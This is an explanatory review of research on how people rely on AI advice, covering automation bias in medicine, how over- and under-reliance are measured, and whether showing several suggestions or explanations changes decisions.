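# One AI suggestion or several, with or without explanations: effects on how far people rely on automated advice

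## Advised decisions and what it means to rely on advice

Many people now get advice from a computer program at work but make the final decision themselves. Radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious areas, and doctors type a patient's symptoms into a chatbot and read the diagnoses it returns. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science study how far people rely on such advice and whether displaying it differently would lead to better decisions. Designers of these programs must choose whether to show one answer or several, and whether to give reasons.

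A doctor in an emergency department has a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. The cause might be a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, an inflamed heart lining or something less serious, such as acid reflux. The hospital's AI model proposes a clot in the lung. This is a *suggestion*, an answer or action that an automated system proposes to the person who makes the final decision. An *adviser* is a source of suggestions, such as the model or a colleague. The number of suggestions can differ from the number of advisers, since one model can suggest three diagnoses and two models can suggest the same one. An *explanation* is anything on the screen that gives grounds for a suggestion, such as a note that the patient has just taken a long flight, a coloured patch over part of a scan, or a few similar past cases.

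*Acceptance* means that the doctor's final decision matches a suggestion on the screen. The word carries no praise, because the suggestion may be wrong. With a single suggestion there are four possible outcomes:

| | The doctor follows it | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The suggestion is right** | A right decision | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| **The suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance: the model's error becomes the doctor's | The doctor escapes the model's error |

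A doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion can still make a wrong decision. For example, a doctor who dismisses the clot may settle on reflux when the patient is having a heart attack. A list of three diagnoses complicates the grid further, because it can contain the right answer and two wrong ones. A doctor who picks a wrong one has both followed a wrong suggestion and rejected the right one.

Accepting most suggestions can be a good policy even when it produces over-reliance. Suppose the model is right for 90 patients in 100 and the doctor, working alone, is right for 80. A doctor who accepts every suggestion gets 90 right, ten more than when working alone, but over-relies in the ten cases where the model is wrong. A researcher who counts only those ten errors would judge the policy a failure.

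Under-reliance can also make decisions much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested, among other explanations, that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

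### Advice at once, or after an initial answer

Experimenters present advice in one of two orders. In the simpler one, the participant sees the case and the suggestion together and gives a single answer. Some real tools work this way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study of radiologists, describes three ways of using AI in screening, one of which is an assistant that advises the radiologist before the decision.

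Researchers see only the final answer. If the doctor writes down "clot in the lung" after the model has suggested it, researchers can't tell whether the doctor would have written it anyway. They can address this by comparing advised cases with similar cases that come without advice.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, made such a comparison. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one dangerous error. In a third of the scenarios the software flagged the dangerous medicine, in a third it missed the danger and raised a false alarm over a safe medicine, and in the rest it gave no alerts. Students missed the dangerous error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect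 ones. The false alarms also increased how often students left out a safe medicine, from 7.4% of scenarios without alerts to 64.3%. Students had a reliable drug reference one click away and had been explicitly told to check the alerts against it.

In the other order, the doctor examines the patient and commits to a diagnosis, the *initial answer*, then sees the suggestion and gives a final answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design, the judge being the person who decides. Researchers can see each change of mind, including the two kinds that matter most, from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Goddard and colleagues, whose 2014 experiment Lyell and colleagues cite, compared general practitioners' answers before and after advice and found that bad advice led a significant number of them to change a correct prescription to a wrong one. A June 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial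 Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used the same order with ten radiology residents, who rated breast images alone and then again with the AI's output in view.

Asking for an initial answer also lets researchers distinguish agreement from influence. If the doctor had already settled on a clot, the matching suggestion did not change the diagnosis, although it still counts as accepted. Asking first takes extra time, and a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may treat advice differently from one who has not, so results from studies that ask for an initial answer may not apply when the advice comes first.

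### An old design question

Engineers were already asking in the 1970s how many options a machine should offer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

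Researchers today usually quote the scale in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces. Its lower levels run as follows:

- Level 1: the computer offers no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
- Level 2: the computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
- Level 3: the computer narrows the selection down to a few.
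- Level 4: the computer suggests one.

At higher levels the computer begins to carry out actions itself, up to level 10, where it decides everything and acts without the human. For the emergency doctor, level 2 would be a menu of every known cause of chest pain, level 3 a list of three, and level 4 the single line "clot in the lung". At each step the machine does more of the search for an answer. The doctor still has to choose among candidates at level 3, but at level 4 the only task left on the screen is to agree or disagree.

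Designers still work at both levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers tools in which a person and an AI agent explore data together through charts, and 20 of its 36 systems offer a few options. One of the 36 has both a module that suggests alternative designs and a simpler one that recommends a single next step. Experiments on explanations have tended to use a single suggestion (level 4). In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the systems required users only to decide whether they agreed with one recommendation. This focus makes it harder to learn what effect explanations have when a system offers several options.

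The scale ranks systems by how much the computer does. It does not predict how people will behave. In the 2025 survey, for example, studies at level 4 reached different conclusions about whether experts over-rely on the advice. Sheridan's book also makes clear that the scale in the original report was never meant as design guidance.

### Automation bias and the single wrong suggestion

Over-reliance occurs in a particular decision, as when a doctor follows a wrong suggestion about one patient. Researchers suspect that a tendency called *automation bias* is behind many such cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The bias can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to overlook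 a problem because the system did not point it out (an error of omission), and Lyell's students made both kinds of error.

Medical researchers often cite a radiology experiment on the first form. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, reported on 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which guides what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a single suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestion was always right on the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but wrong on 12 of the next 40.

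| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct category in only one case in five, and even the most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

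These numbers compare radiologists' performance on images with a right suggestion and images with a wrong one, but do not include how the same radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap may therefore come from the help that right suggestions gave, rather than the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that no patient was affected, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The total harm depends heavily on the error rate. If readers are as alert to rare errors as to common ones, a fall of 60 percentage points on 30% of cases lowers overall accuracy by 18 points, while the same fall on 3% of cases lowers it by less than two.

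The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an interface that displayed its results with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that radiologists could switch off. The wrong suggestions misled radiologists despite this simple kind of explanation.

Other experiments include the missing baseline, how readers perform without AI. In a February 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of cases unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. A breast-imaging simulation from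 October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar pattern with newer systems. Misleading output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed steady. Experience clearly helps, but it is hard to tell from groups this small whether it protects completely, as in these two studies, or only partly, as in Dratsch's.

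The AI's omissions can be just as serious. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as advice that there was nothing to find.

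People follow bad advice from humans too, so the machine's authority may not explain all of this. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

According to Bengio and colleagues, people follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of the error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts contributes to both. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people feel accountable for the outcome,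 so designers have some reason to think a different display could help. Bengio and colleagues also report that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract shortcuts such as anchoring, which means staying too close to the first suggestion.

### Two hopes

After the mammography study, Dratsch proposed safeguards that included showing users the probability of each possible output and teaching them how the system reaches its outputs. Most of the experiments on how to display advice test whether measures much like these two help.

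Showing several suggestions may lead people to compare them. A doctor who sees only "clot in the lung" can accept it without considering other causes, but one who also sees "heart attack" and "inflamed heart lining" has to ask what would tell the three apart, and may order the blood test or heart tracing that does so. The list may also contain the right answer when the model's top suggestion is wrong. Both benefits depend on the doctor weighing the entries, because a doctor who accepts the first one without reading further is in practice using a single suggestion.

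The other hope is that explanations help people catch errors. If the explanation for a suggested diagnosis includes a long flight, but the patient has not left town in a year, the doctor has grounds to reject the suggestion. Sánchez doubts that explanations often work like this. Many are approximations that a program computes after the model has made its prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation may also raise trust in right and wrong suggestions alike. Whether an explanation helps may also depend largely on how hard it is to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch.

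## How reliance is measured with one suggestion and with several

Researchers who test whether a list of suggestions or an explanation helps measure reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of over-reliance and eight a rate of under-reliance. Ten used a newer measure that depends on people's initial answers. The term "over-reliance rate" can therefore refer to different measures in two experiments, even when both showed a single suggestion.

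All these measures describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can follow advice they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides the advice is still the best option. Most of the 22 experiments also asked people about their trust, confidence or similar impressions, but their answers can't show whether they followed the right suggestions.

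### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose the emergency doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients has a clot in the lung. The doctor writes down an initial answer, sees the model's yes or no, and answers again. The doctor's initial answer and the model's answer are both correct for 45 patients. Only the model is correct for 25, only the doctor for 15, and neither for the remaining 15. Working alone, the doctor would score 60% and the model 70%.

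The doctor and the model disagree on 40 patients, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. The doctor switches to the model's answer for 15 of the 25 patients where the model is right, and for 9 of the 15 where it is wrong. When the two agree, the doctor never changes the answer.

Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible sequences of initial answer, suggestion and final answer, and show how different schemes label them. The table applies two of these schemes to the example. "Appropriate" means following a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one.

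| Initial answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Patients | Label if every suggestion counts | Label if only initial disagreements count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
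| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts. Schemmer and colleagues defined relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement and switch fractions.

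| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the suggestion ÷ all cases | 84/100 = 84% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the suggestion ÷ initial disagreements | 24/40 = 60% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong suggestions followed ÷ all wrong suggestions | 24/30 = 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions | 10/70 = 14% |
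| RAIR | Switches to a right suggestion ÷ cases with a wrong initial answer and a right suggestion | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| RSR | Right initial answers kept ÷ cases with a right initial answer and a wrong suggestion | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 66/100 = 66% |

The agreement fraction of 84% can overstate reliance, because for 60 of those 84 patients the doctor had given the same answer before seeing the model's. The switch fraction excludes those 60 patients. The term isn't used consistently, though. Raees and Papangelis describe it as the percentage of decisions that people change, and dividing by all 100 decisions would give 24% instead of 60%.

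The over-reliance rate has the same problem. It is 80% if all 30 wrong suggestions are counted, because the doctor ends up with the model's wrong answer for 24 patients. But for 15 of those patients, the doctor was already wrong before seeing the suggestion. If only the other 15 cases are counted, where the doctor's initial answer was right, the rate is 9 out of 15, or 60%, which is 1 minus the RSR.

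RAIR and RSR add up to 1 here because the doctor switched in 60% of disagreements both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Switching at random 60% of the time would have done as well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, expresses this comparison as a single ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. For this doctor, the ratio is 1. Accuracy still rises from 60% to 66%, because the model is right in most of the disagreements, but the doctor would have reached 70% by switching every time.

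*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) had already addressed how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. The 2023 paper tested RAIR and RSR on 200 people who used a simple text classifier to help them judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. Average RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them, a borderline significant difference, while RSR hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Final accuracy was 53.9% and 56.3%, too close to distinguish the groups. Any benefit came from people accepting more correct advice rather than spotting more errors, which final accuracy alone would not have shown.

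When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer's formulas for RAIR and RSR leave those cases out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applied the formulas to such a task, a choice between a common cold, influenza and dengue. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* treats all wrong options on its law-school admission questions as equally wrong, so it counts switching from one wrong option to another as over-reliance. Its measure of "relative self-reliance" can also differ from Schemmer's measure of the same name for the same behaviour.

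### Willingness to follow, and judgement about when

A person can make poor use of advice by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates willingness from judgement with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence they want before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

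d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real targets that the person reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that the person reports as targets. Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Z(0.5) is 0, proportions above 0.5 give positive values, and proportions below it give negative values.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor assesses 100 patients with a clot and 100 without. Unaided, the doctor detects 80 of the clots and wrongly reports a clot in 20 of the other patients. Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. With a model's suggestions, the doctor detects 90 clots but raises 34 false alarms. Z(0.90) is 1.28 and Z(0.34) is −0.41, so d′ is 1.69 and c is −0.43. The doctor has become readier to say "clot" without getting better at recognising one. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but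 there are fewer missed clots and more false alarms. Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind among 290 people solving word puzzles, whose criterion moved when an AI made recommendations while their overall accuracy did not change.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the advice. If "target" means a right suggestion and "yes" means switching to the suggestion, RAIR is the hit rate and 1 minus RSR is the false-alarm rate. For the doctor in the 100-case example, both are 0.60, so d′ is 0. Z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and a participant who sees only a few wrong suggestions can easily score either. Researchers therefore have to adjust extreme scores or pool participants' answers.

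Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, although the literature has no settled definition (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this judges each decision by its outcome, so even a sensible policy of deferring to a very accurate model counts as over-reliance whenever the model errs. The definition can also give contradictory diagnoses. The doctor in the example scores 66% when the model alone scores 70%, which suggests too little reliance, yet 24 of the 34 final errors come from following wrong suggestions, which suggests too much.

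Guo and colleagues compare what people achieve with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the person's own answer and the AI's. They use four scores, given here for the 100-case example on the assumption that a perfect reader of the evidence could always tell who was right:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, here 70.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, here 85, since neither answer is right for the other 15 patients.
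- The constrained benchmark is the ideal score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does when the two disagree. The doctor follows it in 24 of 40 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker would use all 24 on patients where the model is right and miss one, for a score of 84.
- The person's actual score is 66.

The *reliance loss* is the gap between the two benchmarks, and the *discrimination loss* is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark. Here the reliance loss is 1/15, or 0.07, and the discrimination loss is 18/15, or 1.2. This means the doctor follows the model about as often as an ideal decision-maker would, but for the wrong patients.

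That verdict depends heavily on what we assume the patient's notes can show. If nothing in them could show who was right, the best policy would be to follow the model every time, which would score 70. Someone restricted to following it in 60% of disagreements could expect to score 66, as the doctor did. The doctor's whole shortfall from 70 would then be reliance loss. Guo and colleagues mostly used an upper estimate of the benchmark, which assumes that the right answer can be determined in every case, and they confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

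In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. A reanalysis found that they followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that correcting this would have gained them very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answer on, so a display that only made people more sceptical would not have fixed the main problem.

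### Whether to ask for an initial answer

RAIR, RSR and Guo's two losses require people to answer before they see advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for an initial answer in at least one of their studies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also used this design in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them reconsider.

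Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, decided against using RAIR and RSR. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with a model's suggestion on the screen from the start. They calculated over-reliance from all wrong suggestions and under-reliance from all right ones. They gave two main reasons for this. First, people who label data with AI help commonly see the suggestion upfront, so there is no independent answer to compare with their final one. Second, RAIR and RSR ignore every case in which the person and the AI initially agree, even though someone who abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed may deeply distrust the AI.

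Schemmer and colleagues had argued the year before that these cases should be left out. If the initial answer, the suggestion and the final answer are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer differs from both the initial answer and the suggestion, they doubt that it should be called "reliance". They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads a competent person into an error and one that repeats an error the person would have made anyway.

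The 100-case example supports Schemmer on how to interpret a single rate. The doctor's answers before seeing any advice already matched 15 of the model's 30 wrong ones, so a doctor who never saw the advice would still have an "over-reliance rate" of 50% on Lu's definition. But Lu's experiments compared groups, and random assignment makes such comparisons much safer. All participants in the first experiment judged the same 20 reviews with the same model, so people's own mistakes should inflate the rate about equally in every group. The difference between groups can therefore still show the effect of a display, even though the rate overstates the model's influence.

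RAIR and RSR have drawbacks too, because each uses only some of a person's cases. Each of Lu's participants saw five wrong suggestions. Someone who would have got three of those five cases right unaided could only have an RSR of 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and someone who would have got none right could not have an RSR. The cases used also differ from person to person, because a skilled reader's wrong initial answers are mostly on hard cases and a weak reader's are not.

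Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's can also change how they use advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which some people predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again before they saw an algorithm's prediction and others saw it immediately. Those who predicted first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance on the algorithm, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. Researchers studying a tool that shows its suggestion immediately therefore have good reason to use Lu's measures. Ideally, they would also include a group that gets no advice, to show how often people make the model's mistakes on their own.

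### What it means to accept a list

The formulas so far assume one suggestion, which is either right or wrong. A list can be both. Suppose the model now gives three ranked diagnoses for each of 100 patients, and the right one is first for 60 patients, lower down for 25 and missing for 15. Coverage is 85%. The doctor makes these final decisions:

| Position of the right diagnosis | Right final diagnosis | First entry, wrong | Lower entry, wrong | Wrong diagnosis not on the list |
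|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (60) | 50 | – | 6 | 4 |
| Lower on the list (25) | 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing (15) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The doctor accepts the advice for 91 patients if "accepted" means choosing anything on the list, but for 67 if it means choosing the first entry. The first count also rises almost automatically as the list gets longer, because a longer list includes more of the answers people would have given anyway.

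The rates differ even more for over-reliance, although they all come from the same 100 decisions. The first entry is wrong for 40 patients, and the doctor follows it for 17 of them, or 42.5%. Every list of three contains at least two wrong diagnoses, so a researcher could instead count how often the doctor chooses a wrong entry across all 100 lists, which gives 29%. Counting only the 15 lists without the right diagnosis gives 80%, because the doctor chooses an entry from 12 of them.

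Choosing any wrong entry is over-reliance, but reporting lists with and without the right answer separately is useful. When the right diagnosis was on the list (85 patients), the doctor chose it 73% of the time, chose a wrong entry 20% of the time and went outside the list 7% of the time. When it was missing, the doctor chose a wrong entry 80% of the time. Choosing wrongly when the right answer is listed is a failure to compare the entries properly, while choosing from a list without it is a failure to look further, and the two probably need different remedies. The 17 wrong choices in the first group are also under-reliance, so adding the over-reliance and under-reliance counts would count those patients twice.

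RAIR is fairly easy to apply to lists. Among patients for whom the doctor's initial answer was wrong and the list included the right one, it is the share for whom the doctor switches to the right one. RSR is harder to apply because a list can include the doctor's correct initial answer along with two wrong diagnoses, so that it both confirms and contradicts that answer. Researchers should calculate one RSR for lists that omit the doctor's right answer and another for lists that include it, since keeping an answer that appears on the screen is presumably much easier.

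### Second opinions and panels

When people receive suggestions from two advisers, researchers must decide which adviser to measure reliance on. Lu and colleagues added second opinions from other people, or supposedly from another AI, but scored reliance only on the main model so that the measure would be the same with and without a second opinion. In a yes-or-no task, a person who sides with a second opinion against the model's correct suggestion under-relies on the model and over-relies on the second adviser. The score for the main model alone cannot show whether people reject its suggestions because they have thought harder or because they are following the second adviser instead.

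*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) defined reliance on a panel of AI advisers as following the majority. The panels had one, three or five advisers and each question had two possible answers, so there was always a majority. With four advisers, or a dozen possible diagnoses, there may be none. The definition also gives the same score for following a unanimous panel and one split three to two, although the evidence is very different. And the majority's answer can change as the panel grows, so agreement might rise because the advice changed rather than because the person relied on it more. Agreement rose with panel size in one of the three tasks, but Tsuchiya and Baba did not treat this as greater reliance because no other measure rose with it.

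Some displays show the parts of a single suggestion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Everyone saw the combined suggestion and was scored on whether they followed it, but only some also saw the two separate assessments. An overall measure of appropriate reliance was slightly higher for those who did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers counted following right suggestions and overruling wrong ones separately, people who saw the two assessments agree followed more suggestions, both right and wrong. Because the system was right 75% of the time, following it more often could improve the overall score even if people were no better at judging which suggestions were right.

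### Definitions that allow comparison

The following definitions fit each display. They keep the same meaning across experiments, as long as researchers state which display they used.

| Display | Acceptance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | Final answer matches it | Following it when wrong | Rejecting it when right |
| List from one adviser | Final answer matches any entry; matches with the first entry reported separately | Choosing a wrong entry, reported separately for lists with and without the right answer | Giving any other answer when the right one is listed |
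| Suggestion with a second opinion | Final answer matches the main suggestion, reported separately for agreement and disagreement between advisers | Following the main suggestion when wrong | Rejecting the main suggestion when right |
| Panel | Final answer matches the majority, reported separately for each split of opinion | Following a wrong majority | Rejecting a right majority |

Most of these rates describe behaviour within one display and can't be used to compare displays. Acceptance rates of 91% for lists and 75% for single suggestions are weak evidence of which group relied more, because the lists contained more answers that a participant's own answer could match.

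Researchers can compare final accuracy across displays if similar people judge the same cases. They can also compare changes from the initial answer. In the yes-or-no example, the doctor corrected 15 of 40 wrong initial answers (37.5%) and changed 9 of 60 right ones to wrong (15%). Both denominators depend only on the doctor's answers before seeing any advice, so researchers can calculate the same two rates for a list, a panel or an explanation. These rates measure the effect of the whole display, including any extra right answers it contains, not just people's readiness to follow it.

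Researchers can isolate the influence of the model's best guess by checking how often people's final answers match the model's first choice when that choice is wrong. This works for people who see a single suggestion, a list with the same first entry, or no advice, since the model's first choice can be recorded without being shown. When people see a panel of advisers, one adviser has to appear in every condition to serve as the reference. A low match rate is not enough to show better judgement, because a person who avoids a wrong first entry may pick a wrong second one.

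Guo's framework would need to be extended to cover lists, since it allows only two choices, the person's answer and the AI's. With a list of three, an ideal decision-maker could choose among up to four answers, so the benchmark would rise with the list's coverage. A longer list could then increase the discrimination loss even if people's decisions stayed the same.

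## A fixed list in place of one suggestion

A model that produces a best guess can usually produce the next few as well. The simplest way to show them is a *top-k list*, which gives the k answers the model rates most likely, with k the same for every case. If k is three, the emergency doctor might see "clot in the lung, heart attack, inflamed heart lining" for one patient. The doctor would see three diagnoses for every other patient too, whether the model is almost certain or close to guessing. Replacing the single best answer (*top-1*) with such a list may change how often the doctor accepts a suggestion and how often the doctor is right, but a rise in one doesn't necessarily mean a rise in the other.

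### Whether people accept more when they see more

One worry about lists is *choice overload*, where a harder decision may lead people to put it off or stay with what they were already doing. The best-known medical evidence comes from *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995), a postal survey that presented written cases to doctors and members of Ontario's parliament. The 287 family doctors who replied read about a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. Half could prescribe one new medicine or none, and the rest could choose between two similar medicines or none. When one medicine was available, 72% of doctors prescribed it, but when two were available, only 53% prescribed either. Neurologists and neurosurgeons showed a similar shift when ranking patients for artery surgery, as did legislators considering whether to close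 a hospital.

Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, counted 622 citations of the 1995 article. Its authors had been fairly cautious, calling the psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions" in Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

A later study only partly reproduced the result. Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, mailed an osteoarthritis case to physicians in Indiana and received 192 replies. Physicians prescribed about equally often whether they were offered one medicine (54.5%) or two (56.0%). Those who did not supervise medical students did show overload, putting off prescribing more often with two options (63%) than with one (33.3%), while supervisors tended the other way. Roswarski and Murray concluded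 that supervising students protects doctors from the bias, but the evidence for this is weak because the whole sample shows no effect and the subgroup difference only just reaches statistical significance.

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), a larger trial in primary care, found the opposite of overload. In May 2024, the trial gave 402 US physicians two written cases online, each with a current plan and either one alternative or several. All the alternatives involved anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs, which include ibuprofen).

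The hip-pain case was an updated version of the 1995 one. The current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternative was to refer and also start an NSAID. In the back-pain case, the patient had asked for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested an NSAID instead. Physicians in the comparison group saw one NSAID in each case. The others saw two in the hip case and two, three or four in the back case.

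| Case | Chose an alternative when shown one | Chose an alternative when shown several |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

After adjustment for each physician having answered twice, the odds of choosing an alternative (the chance of choosing one divided by the chance of not choosing one) were 1.90 times as high when several were offered (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). Offering more than two brought no further increase. In the back-pain case, 55.2% of physicians chose an NSAID when offered two, 58.8% when offered three and 55.2% when offered four.

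Why the hip-pain result reversed is unclear. Altinger and colleagues mention three possible explanations, but tested none of them: doctors now know more about treating osteoarthritis, the new study's options specified dose and frequency, and it recruited from 46 states instead of one region. They also quote the 1995 result as a fall from 47% to 28%, whereas the original abstract gives 72% and 53%. The drop is 19 points in both, but each figure in one pair is 100 minus a figure in the other, so one account probably has the rates of prescribing and not prescribing swapped.

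None of these experiments used an AI model, and the 2025 trial offered no wrong options. The researchers wrote the alerts, chose NSAIDs with similar risks and benefits, made sure the current plan was also reasonable, and told physicians to assume that no single answer was right. The trial therefore measures acceptance and cannot show over-reliance. If a model had proposed the drugs and some had been dangerous for the patient, the same rise from 44% to 62% could have meant more harm.

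### How much of the rise is automatic

Longer lists get more clicks even from people who aren't reading. A physician who chose at random between the current plan and the alternatives would pick an alternative half the time with one on offer and four times in five with four. Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, provides a more realistic baseline. It assigns each option a fixed value, and the chance of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of everything on offer:

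P(option i) = vᵢ ÷ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Under this rule, a new option takes customers from the existing options in proportion to their current shares, so the odds between any two existing options stay the same.

The back-pain case is simple enough to test it. If the opioid plan has a value of 1 and each NSAID has a value of w, the chance of choosing the NSAID when only one is offered is w ÷ (1 + w). Setting that equal to the observed 30.5% gives w = 0.44. With n equally attractive NSAIDs, the chance of choosing an NSAID is nw ÷ (1 + nw).

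| NSAIDs offered | Random choice | Luce's rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30.5% (fitted) | 30.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 55.2% |

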